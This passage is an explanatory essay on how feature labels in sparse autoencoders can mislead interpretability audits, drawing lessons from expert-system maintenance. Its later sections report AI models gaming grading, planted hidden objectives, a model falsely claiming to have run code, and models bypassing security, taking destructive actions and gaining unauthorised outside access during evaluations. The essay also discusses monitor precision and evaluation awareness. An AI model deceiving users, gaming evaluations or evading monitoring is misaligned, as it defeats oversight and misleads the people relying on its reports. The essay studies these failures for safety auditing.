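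Better evidence comes from hospital use. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, which a trainee pathologist in Sydney built up to about 2,000 rules, adding all but 200 after the system went into service. In a later commercial system with 3,000 rules, experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and around ten or fewer in each later year. Judging by these figures, maintenance continued but became manageable. Compton owns a small share of the company that sells this technology.

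A library of old cases may not reveal that a concept has broadened if it stores only final answers, because every case might still produce the right treatment after "significant" had acquired a second meaning. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) distinguishes libraries that record only inputs and outputs from those that also record the reasoning between them. The second kind could help here if someone had noted for each case whether the organism should count as significant and why.

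Developers can't easily fill gaps in a library by inventing cases, either. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* warns that experts' answers become rather speculative when the data look unlike anything they have seen. But a researcher testing a feature can record a model's activations on an unusual text as easily as on any other.

### How often names mislead

Clancey and Compton wrote about systems they knew well, after those systems had caused them trouble. Case histories like these can show that a failure happens and how, but not how often, because nobody chose the systems or the terms at random. MYCIN may have had hundreds of terms that every later reader understood correctly.

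A study by Mildred Shaw, which Menzies summarises, measured understanding directly. Geologists built knowledge bases for the same subject, then reviewed one another's and, twelve weeks later, their own. One expert understood only about three-fifths of her own earlier work. In one pairing, an expert understood 31.2% of a colleague's knowledge base and agreed with 8.3%. Menzies selected these examples from a small group, so they don't give a general rate, but they do show that even a rule's author can later fail to understand it.

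Researchers could estimate how often feature labels mislead readers by drawing labels at random from a public directory, asking new readers what each one implies about unseen passages, and running the model to check their answers.

### Hidden units that had names before training

In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed KBANN, a method that converted an expert's rules into a neural network and then trained it on examples. Each intermediate conclusion in the rules became a hidden unit, so these units had names from the start.

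For a rule with *n* conditions that must all hold, the unit receives a weight of 4 from each condition and has a threshold of 4(*n* − ½). Its output is:

output = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*sum* − *threshold*)</sup>)

where *sum* adds up the weights of the conditions that hold. With two conditions, the threshold is 6. If both hold, the sum is 8 and the output is 0.88, which counts as true. If only one holds, the output is 0.12.

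Suppose someone built a unit called "adult alcoholic" from the last two conditions of RULE535. Training might then change the weight for age from 4 to 1 and the weight for alcoholism from 4 to 7.

| Patient | Output before training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic adult | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other adult | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Alcoholic aged 16 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The unit would now respond to alcoholism at almost any age. If the test cases included no young alcoholics, the network's accuracy could not reveal the change.

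Towell and Shavlik also converted trained networks back into rules. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), they assumed that training had not significantly changed what the units meant, which let them print the new rules with the old names. Someone who read the new rule for "adult alcoholic" could see that age had almost dropped out of it, but someone who saw the name only as a condition in another rule would probably assume it still meant an adult.

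### Labels after fine-tuning

Researchers label features in a trained model, but its developers may later fine-tune it (train it further). Like a KBANN unit's original name, a label assigned before this further training may no longer describe what the feature represents.

A feature's label can become inaccurate after fine-tuning even if the autoencoder is fixed, because fine-tuning changes the activations that the encoder receives. Suppose a lie gave feature 11,402 a total of 3 before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning shifts the activations enough to lower that total by 4, it falls below zero and the feature no longer activates on that lie, even though its number, direction and label are unchanged.

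In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested whether autoencoders trained on a base model could still reconstruct the activations of its chat version. They usually could, but an early Gemma model was an exception. Poor reconstruction suggests that old labels may no longer apply, but good reconstruction is only mildly reassuring, because the score averages over thousands of features and one of them could still have changed its meaning.

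Researchers can also misjudge what fine-tuning has added. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a type of autoencoder trained on both models at once. Others had suggested that features found only in the chat model were concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. Minder and colleagues found that the standard training method often made features look exclusive to the chat model when the base model had them too, so the name "chat-only" was wrong for those features even if the labels for their content were right.

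Neither result measures how many labels stop fitting after fine-tuning. An auditor could measure this by treating each label's test passages as cornerstone cases and rerunning them on the new model. For feature 11,402, these cases would include plain lies, polite lies and the recipe with a secret ingredient, stored with their original activations. The argument for this method rests on an analogy with expert systems, but rerunning the cases would take less work for a network, since nobody has to ask an expert for the answers.

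### Features that split or absorb one another

A label can also stop fitting when researchers train a new autoencoder on an unchanged model. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), describes one such case. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A version with 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to letters in base64, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text. The old label was correct, but applying it to just one of the new features would overstate what that feature covered. He and colleagues found that features can also split between autoencoders of the same size that start from different random values.

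Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues studied features that seemed to detect a word's first letter. One appeared to respond to words starting with S but stayed inactive on "short", where a more specific feature was active instead.

Autoencoder training encourages this because it rewards reconstructing an activation with fewer active features. Suppose the model's activation on "short" is *s* + *t*, where *s* is the direction for "starts with S" and *t* is the direction for everything else about the word. An autoencoder with separate features for *s* and *t* needs both to reconstruct the activation. If the second feature's direction is instead *s* + *t*, that feature alone can reconstruct it equally well.

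Absorption narrows what a feature responds to while its label stays the same, whereas concept broadening widened the meaning of "significant". For example, a "deception" feature might stop responding to insurance fraud because a separate feature responds to it instead. The separate feature resembles an exception in ripple-down rules, but there the program stores each exception directly under the rule it overrides. The insurance fraud feature could be any of the other 16,383, and an auditor couldn't tell from the label "deception" that they should look for it.

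## Tests where the right answer is known

Prediction tests can show what activates a feature, and interventions can show what changing it does. But they can't show that the feature is one of the concepts the model works with, because nobody has an independent list of those concepts. Knowledge engineers also had no independent record of what a specialist knew, so they could often only compare a method's results with somebody's opinion. Some researchers in both fields have therefore tested methods on simulated experts and specially prepared networks, where they know the right answer because they supplied it.

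### Why elicitation methods were hard to compare

Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, reviewed more than a decade of experiments, many by their own group. They thought a reliable study needed more than 20 experts, but experts were scarce, and several studies had eight or fewer per subject. One small study found that showing experts the rules from earlier sessions affected how much knowledge they produced, but a study three times the size found no such effect.

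The researchers also lacked a gold standard, since there was usually no greater expert to check a specialist's knowledge. One team asked an expert to criticise his own earlier session. Others used students, whose teachers could supply the right answers, although students may not reason as experts do. In an experiment with 32 geology students, the students made very few mistakes when they identified rocks aloud, but the knowledge elicited from each one covered only about 30% of the subject. The knowledge from all 32 combined covered it well. The researchers concluded that a single session leaves out much of the decision making behind a correct answer. They could measure this gap only because they had the teachers' answers.

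Differences between knowledge engineers were another problem. In a 1995 experiment, 29 engineers had three hours to turn two transcripts about respiratory disease into a knowledge base. Those who worked without a guiding model identified 75% of the diseases. Those with a detailed model of diagnosis identified 55%, and those with a simpler scheme for sorting knowledge identified 50%. This result went against the field's recommendation to use such models. But 26 other engineers who had agreed to take part never returned usable work, and one group had fewer people who were active in the field.

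A later project gave several research groups the same material about igneous rocks. Some groups used textbooks instead, and most kept no record of how they worked. If one group had built a better system, nobody could have told whether its method, its material or its engineer was responsible.

### Simulated experts

Paul Compton's group got around the shortage of experts by having a program play the expert, as in the test of ripple-down rules by Kang and colleagues. The procedure had five steps:

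1. A learning program builds a rule base from a complete set of cases. This rule base plays the expert.
2. The system under test starts with no rules.
3. Both classify the next case. If they agree, they move on to another.
4. If they disagree, the system adds a rule, using conditions from the expert's own rules that distinguish the new case from stored ones.
5. The researchers test the growing system on the last quarter of the cases, which they have held back.

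They could repeat the experiment with the cases in nine different orders and vary the expert's skill. The most skilled version used every suitable condition from its rules, weaker versions used only one, and the weakest chose conditions at random. All versions except the random one had to compare a new case with an average of two to six stored cases before a rule was specific enough. The random version sometimes needed as many as 19 comparisons.

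The researchers compared the systems by their errors, size and the number of corrections they needed. They did not match the recovered rules with the expert's rules one by one, so the test, like MYCIN's blinded evaluation, covered the decisions but not the reasoning behind them.

Compton and Cao (2006), in *Evaluation of Incremental Knowledge Acquisition with Simulated Experts*, described an expert by the probability that a rule covers a case it shouldn't and the probability that it leaves out a case it should cover. They took this approach from Cao and Compton (2005), in *A Simulation Framework for Knowledge Acquisition Evaluation*. Both probabilities were 0.2 for a "good" expert and 0.3 for an "average" one. Over 100,000 simulated cases, checking new rules against cornerstone cases made little difference for the good expert but greatly reduced the number of sessions the average expert needed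 to correct the system. The values were arbitrary, and Compton and Cao do not claim that the model accurately reflects real life.

Labels can be too broad or too narrow in the same way, as in Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks.

Results from *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* allow a rough comparison between a simulated expert and a real one. The system warned when a case had a value outside the range its rules had handled before. With a simulated expert and thyroid cases, it gave no warning for 8% of its errors. In an earlier study, where a human expert had rebuilt 600 rules by hand, the system warned about every error. The researchers attribute the difference to the human's superior expertise. However, the earlier system gave unnecessary warnings on about 40% of cases, compared with about 15% in one of the simulated tests. A system that warns more often will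 catch more errors even if its rules are no better.

### Features that researchers create themselves

A hidden unit has a known function if someone sets its weights by hand, as Towell and Shavlik's method did before training began. Researchers can also invent the activations. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions to serve as the true features and combined about 20 of them at a time into a list of 100 numbers:

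*x* = Σ *b*<sub>i</sub>*c*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is a feature's direction, *b*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is its strength. The researchers trained four types of autoencoder on these lists, giving each the correct number of features and average number of active features. They then looked for the autoencoder direction closest to each true feature.

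| Type of autoencoder | Features recovered when all were equally common | Features recovered when some were much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the second experiment, the most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features, even though their reconstructions looked reasonable, accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. If deception is rare in an autoencoder's training text, the autoencoder may have no feature for it, and a labeller may give the name "deception" to the closest feature it does have.

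TopK's result on equally common features shows that they could be recovered, so the task itself doesn't explain why the other types failed. But TopK's score fell by more than half when the researchers changed how often the features occurred. A language model's activations may also differ from sums of independent random directions in ways that make recovery easier or harder.

Networks that play board games are more realistic test cases because their features come from training, and researchers still know the position on the board. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier tests on chess and Othello that measured how well an autoencoder's features could reconstruct the board. The weakness of these tests is that a network may not represent the game in the terms people use.

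### Supervised features as a reference

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) raise the same concern in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They therefore chose a task whose mechanism other researchers had already traced inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three facts describe each sentence: who receives the drink, who gives it, and whose name comes first.

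The researchers calculated a reference feature for each possible value of these facts. For Mary as the recipient, for example:

*u*<sub>Mary</sub> = (average activation when Mary is the recipient) − (average activation over all sentences)

These features are supervised, meaning the researchers used the known answers to find them. To change the recipient from Mary to Mike, they subtracted *u*<sub>Mary</sub> from the activation and added *u*<sub>Mike</sub>. The edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next word as when they inserted the activation from a real sentence about Mike.

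They then tried to make the same edits with a sparse autoencoder, removing one feature and adding another. In one version, they chose the pair of features that brought the activation closest to the target, whatever the features meant. In the other, they chose the features that best matched each name, as someone relying on labels would.

Basic autoencoders did much worse than the reference features, and those trained on general text did worse still. Newer types, especially TopK, came close to the reference features when trained on sentences from the task. They did best when the researchers chose which features to edit without considering what the features meant, so a feature that matched a name well was not necessarily the best one to edit.

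Makelov and colleagues also tested an autoencoder with its directions frozen at random values, and it performed significantly worse than the trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no difference in their editing test, where the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

Venhoff and colleagues wanted to build reference features for tasks that nobody had traced by hand. They changed one fact in a sentence and estimated how much the resulting change at each connection in the model would affect its answer:

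effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) · (average gradient)

The gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the activation. The researchers averaged the estimates over 250 pairs of sentences, chose the connections with the largest effects, and calculated supervised features at those connections. Edits with these features succeeded more than 90% of the time on the Mary and John task, and more than 80% of the time on a task in which three different models had to continue a repeated pattern.

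Publicly available autoencoders fell well short. In GPT-2 Small, changing as many as 16 features often failed to alter the answer about who gave the drink. In Gemma 2 2B, changing 16 features succeeded 40 to 50% of the time at the connections where editing worked best. Part of this gap may come from a shortcut in the method, which applied autoencoders trained on the combined output of many components to the outputs of individual attention heads.

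A supervised feature's name is correct by construction, but researchers can only build these features for facts they thought to include. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this as a central limitation. For feature 11,402, a researcher could write matching honest and deceptive messages and calculate a reference feature for the difference between them. This would provide a standard for the researcher's definition of deception, in messages of that kind.

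### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network provides the opposite kind of known answer, because it can't contain a learned concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers, and with the same models before training. As a further control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word.

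A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the marked words in a set of passages were the right ones. For the largest Pythia model, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained one, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. An earlier study of one-layer models also found that label scores distinguished the two.

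The labels on a random network can be correct. The network has learned nothing, but it still turns each word into its own consistent pattern of numbers, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. If a feature is active only on "secret", then "the word 'secret'" is a correct label for it.

To see what the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

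*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is token *i*'s share of the feature's total activity. *H* is zero for a feature that is active on a single token, and rises as the activity spreads over more of them. In trained models it increased towards the later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and did not show this increase. Spread alone doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, though, since it was high for the noise control too.

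An auditor could use an untrained network as a baseline for the label "deception", but should choose test passages where individual words don't give away the answer. It would be much harder to separate polite lies from recipes with secret ingredients using a random network's features than to separate passages that contain the word "lie" from passages that don't.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder but kept the trained language model, so their control tests something different. Training could still adjust the other parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction could also move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to the starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That version's high scores are therefore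 weaker evidence against label scoring than they seem.

### Models trained to hide an aim

Researchers can also plant an aim in a whole model and test whether people who haven't been told the aim can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that this training had not rewarded, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

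Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The experiment can't show how much the autoencoders' labelled features helped, because every team that could examine features could also read the training data.

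*AuditBench* (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator, which allowed many more trials. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation. Tools that examined a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only questioned the model. Models that had learned their planted behaviour from specially written documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations.

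### From planted answers to unplanted ones

If a method misses a planted answer under favourable conditions, researchers need a good explanation before they rely on it elsewhere. Success is harder to generalise. Changes in how researchers prepared the test caused both TopK's drop from 99.9% to 43% and the differences between *AuditBench* models. A concept that develops during ordinary training might also be rarer, more spread out or more mixed with other concepts than any planted one. Researchers can plant only what they can describe, so these tests provide little evidence about features people have no word for.

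Teams in an auditing game also have an advantage because they can assume there is something to find. Suppose a method detects 75% of planted aims but also reports a hidden aim in 20% of models that have none. If one released model in 100 had a hidden aim, only about 4% of the method's alarms would be correct. To measure the false alarm rate, researchers would need to include models with nothing planted, without telling the teams which ones they were.

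Shadbolt and colleagues faced a similar question about whether students could stand in for experts, and proposed running the same experiments on both. Researchers could likewise test methods for networks on planted concepts and on concepts already traced in ordinary models, such as the names in the Mary and John task. If the methods that did best on one set also did best on the other, planted concepts would be a reasonable guide to which method to use. An auditor would still have to test whether the label "deception" fits feature 11,402.

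## Named features in safety audits

Developers name the internal patterns of newly trained models, although they have no planted aim to check their findings against. Some describe the results in system cards, the reports on tests and risks that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2026 system cards for its Claude models contain several examples.

### Flagging transcripts for review

For Claude Mythos Preview, which went to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card, researchers identified features for concepts such as reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion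 summary, explains that the pipeline flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached its 99th percentile.

The flagged transcripts included manipulation and bypassing security. In another transcript, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and feature 96,697, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active on words such as "dishonest". Readers can confirm the workaround from the transcript, but it is harder to confirm that the model represented it as shameful, because the same feature might be active when a model explains why a dishonest advert is illegal.

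A percentile threshold, such as the top 1% of transcripts for each feature, also flags transcripts even if the model never manipulated anyone. The number of flagged transcripts therefore doesn't measure how common manipulation is, and any conclusion depends on what reviewers find in them.

Anthropic also used directions for concepts it had named in advance. *Emotion Probes* describes how researchers recorded a model's activations on synthetic stories whose characters felt a particular emotion, then used those activations to find a direction for it. Adding the direction shifted the model's behaviour in ways consistent with the emotion. In one analysis, adding directions for positive emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. That result would be just as useful if someone replaced each direction's name with a code such as G0034, as McDermott might have suggested. The name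 matters if an auditor infers from it that the model itself was happy, because the direction came from stories about characters' emotions.

### Descriptions in place of labels

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses sentences written by a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's internal activity. A Claude-based investigator read each transcript alongside these descriptions and looked for places where the descriptions differed from or went beyond the model's words. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

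One group was "fabrication awareness". In a coding session where the model could not run code, it rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively "in my runs". The descriptions at those words included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

The transcript is enough to prove the report false. According to the descriptions, the model also represented the report as false while writing it, which would make it a lie rather than a mistake. But a model given only the transcript might have written the same descriptions. The researchers could test this, and also count how often the descriptions mention fabrication when a model reports a real run.

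In another case, the model talked for many simulated months with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but one description called the conversation a "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's visible reasoning included a brief question about whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test, which gives the description some support. Since the conversation was artificial, the researchers would need similar conversations with real users to learn how often the descriptions wrongly mention grading.

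These cases can't show how common either pattern is. The researchers mostly chose transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Claude was both the subject and the investigator. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour more leniently when told that Claude was responsible, but by only 0.1 points out of 10. An investigator could also share the subject's blind spots, which this test of favouritism doesn't measure.

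Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment. It had drawn a less reassuring conclusion in the June card for Claude Mythos 5, where it wrote that when the model took reckless or destructive actions, interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware they were "transgressive".

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic therefore suppressed the internal patterns it had associated with evaluation awareness and repeated its behavioural tests. According to the results Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the suppression made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations.

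Anthropic offered two explanations. Ordinary tests might underestimate how readily the model would help with misuse in real use, or the model's way of recognising misuse might include checking whether it is being tested, both in tests and with real users. Mowshowitz thought the second explanation should be fairly easy to test by checking whether the patterns are also active during real misuse attempts. If they are, "suspicion" might be a better label than "evaluation awareness".

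Anthropic reported a broader measure for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the tools' readouts connected the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

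That article's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A judge can read that the model made a choice because it suspected a test, but finding out what it would have done if it hadn't requires a comparison.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose Mythos 5.2 misbehaves in 1% of transcripts when it is aware of a test and in 3% when it is not. The audit would find a rate of

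0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 3% ≈ 2.1%

If the model almost never suspects a test in real use, the rate there would be closer to 3%. If awareness of being tested has no effect, the audit's estimate would be the same even if every transcript scored 10.

Claude Fable 5 is the general-release version of Mythos 5. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the system card that, in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance by making it hedge, but did not affect the code.

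### How much the risk ratings depend on labels

Feature labels are only part of the evidence in Anthropic's overall safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to doubt that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training processes it used, and its alignment assessment. The alignment assessment includes the evidence from model internals. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

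In September Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything it found in the activations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for the newer model, but described such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes". If so, nobody can calculate how much a wrong feature label would change them.

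### Labels as reading aids

Tatsat and Shater (2026), two analysts at the bank Barclays, gave labels a smaller role in *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of AI agents. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's sparse autoencoder features from just before each step. One probe predicted whether the step required a tool, such as a search or a calculation. Another predicted whether the tool's action would be low, medium or high risk.

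The probes use the features' values, so removing the labels would not change the probes' predictions. A language model labeled a few important features based on their strongest examples. Tatsat and Shater describe these labels as "interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

Their caution seems justified. Of the five features that best predicted risk in the open model GPT-OSS 20B, one had the plausible label "password generation / programming", but another was labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges". An analyst who saw the second label might dismiss the warning, or invent a reason why motivation makes an action risky.

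The researchers also set important features to zero. Removing the top ten changed the tool probe's answer on four of ten steps in GPT-OSS, while removing random features had negligible effects. They edited only the values that the probe received, so the experiment shows which features the monitor uses, not which ones lead the model to call a tool. Tatsat and Shater make the same distinction.

Probes that read the raw activations were more accurate on held-out data.

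| Model | Tool probe using raw activations | Tool probe using features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% |

On a different benchmark, the feature-based probe did better for GPT-OSS and worse for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater kept the features because an analyst investigating a failure can see which ones contributed to a warning.

### A hypothetical test of "the model intends to mislead the user"

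Suppose an auditor wants to use feature 11,402 as evidence that a model intends to mislead its user. "Intends to mislead its user" is a stronger label than "deception" because it specifies who is deceiving whom and attributes an intention to the model. All the results in this example are invented.

The auditor begins by writing a claim that the tests could contradict:

*In English conversations with version 1 of the model, feature 11,402 rises above 12 when the model tells the user something that conflicts with information it has, and would have told the truth if the user already had that information.*

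The last condition is a rough test of intention. A model that falsely reports that its code passed a test may have misread the result. To check, the auditor can repeat the conversation with the failure already visible to the user. A model that misread the result should make the same mistake, but one that was trying to mislead the user has less reason to. The claim does not cover misleading statements that are literally true, so passing the tests would not show that the feature detects them.

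The auditor also sets the pass marks before looking at any results. The feature must be active on at least 90% of lies, at most 1% of ordinary honest conversations, and at most 5% of each type of close negative. Removing it must reduce false reports by at least half compared with removing random features.

Three people then name the feature without seeing the claim or the names the others chose. Each gets a different sample of passages from the feature's whole range of activation. They suggest "lying", "claiming something false" and "a character tricking someone". Nobody mentions the user or the model's intentions. The auditor uses the differences between the names to choose close negatives.

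| Close negative | Alternative it tests | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a swindler's dialogue for a story | Deception by anyone | 30 of 100 |
| The model quotes a witness's lie from a trial | Deception that the text only reports | 12 of 100 |
| The model gives a wrong date and has no information that contradicts it | Any false statement | 2 of 100 |
| The model admits that it made up an earlier result | Discussion of deception | 9 of 100 |

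On the main test, the feature is active in 900 of 1,000 conversations with lies and 10 of 1,000 ordinary honest ones, which meets both targets, but it fails on three of the four types of close negative.

For the intervention, the auditor uses a coding task in which the model often reports success after a failed test. The auditor runs this task 100 times under each condition.

| Condition | False reports |
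|---|---|
| No change | 40 |
| Feature 11,402 removed | 16 |
| Random features removed, with an equally large change to the activations | 39 |
| Feature 11,402 raised within its natural range | 58 |

The auditor checks that the model didn't just stop reporting results. With the feature removed, 82 reports are truthful and two are unreadable. The drop from 40 to 16 is also unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 36 percentage points.

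The model evidently uses the feature when it makes false reports, but the feature is also active on fictional and quoted lies, so the auditor has to reject the label "the model intends to mislead the user". "Deception by the model or somebody else" would fit the results better, but the auditor should test that label on new passages because it is based on the current ones.

A label that passes the tests applies only under the conditions stated in the claim. The auditor records that someone must repeat the tests if the developers train the model further, retrain the autoencoder, change the threshold of 12, or use the feature in another language or type of task. The stored passages can serve as cornerstone cases for the retest. Under this rule, descriptions based on an early snapshot, like those for Mythos 5.1, would need another check on the released model.

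### One real case in 10,000

Suppose the auditor still wants to use the feature as an alarm for lies to users. It detects 90% of them and gives false alarms on 1% of other conversations. Its precision depends heavily on how common the lies are.

| | Balanced test | A million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with a lie to the user | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other transcripts | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Lies detected | 900 | 90 |
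| False alarms | 10 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% |

If *d* is the detection rate, *a* is the false alarm rate and *p* is the proportion of transcripts that contain a lie, then:

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *a*(1 − *p*))

A rate of 100 in a million, or 0.01%, is plausible for serious misbehaviour. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

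If 2% of honest transcripts are fiction and the feature is active on 30% of those, fiction accounts for about 6,000 of the 9,999 false alarms. Even a perfect fiction filter would leave about 4,000 false alarms and raise precision to only about 2%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000.

A second check on the flagged transcripts can help much more. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms remain, for a precision of 45%. But if the second check is a language model that also mistakes fiction for deception, its mistakes aren't independent and many more false alarms remain.

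Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a large two-stage search carried out in 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The two stages found the same four incidents and no others as severe, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

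### What 50 tests without a failure can show

An auditor might also run 50 tests designed to provoke deception and find none. That doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If the model fails each test independently with probability *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in 50 tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies:

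(1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup> = 0.05

This gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 0.058, or about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. Lowering the limit to 1% requires about 300 tests without a failure, and lowering it to one in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Fifty rewordings of one scenario may be closer to one test than to fifty. If the model behaves better because it recognises the tests, even 30,000 of them could give too low an estimate of how often it misbehaves.

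A model could also misbehave so rarely that a developer's tests are unlikely to catch it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could act this rarely by asking it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In three settings where the model had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts. This is good evidence that it couldn't match the 1% rate. But the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.075%, which would still allow about 750 actions in a million attempts.

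The same calculation applies to missed cases. Anthropic's large search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but a search that missed as many as 53% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so they provide even less information about other kinds of incidents.

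### Can a label support a safety claim?

Auditors have the strongest reason to use internal evidence when a model's words are unreliable. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An auditor who reads only the text could miss a deliberate omission that internal evidence might reveal. Interventions like the one on Opus 4.6 can also show that a pattern affects behaviour even when its name is imperfect.

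Sceptics question whether named features add much to simpler methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes attempts to use features for practical work such as lie detection, and concludes that they generally did no better than simpler methods. Tatsat and Shater's results on held-out data also support this conclusion. A raw probe has no label that could mislead people, but it is still trained to detect a target such as "deception", and it can learn the wrong thing from its training examples.

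The two sides disagree less about using labels to decide where to look. In the example with a million transcripts, the feature flags about 10,000, which contain 90 of the 100 lies. Reviewers would find a lie in roughly one of every 112 flagged transcripts, compared with one in 10,000 if they chose at random. They don't need to trust the label, because they read each transcript before drawing a conclusion.

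A claim that a model is safe depends on the transcripts nobody reads, so what matters most is how many real cases the feature misses. Low precision makes the review expensive but doesn't invalidate the claim. Suppose reviewers read every flagged transcript from another million and find no lies. If the feature really detects 90% of lies, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that there are no more than about three per million transcripts:

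3 / (0.9 × 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0000033

But the 90% came from one set of test conversations. If the feature detects only 10% of the lies in real use, the limit rises to 30 per million. If it detects none of them, the search provides no limit.
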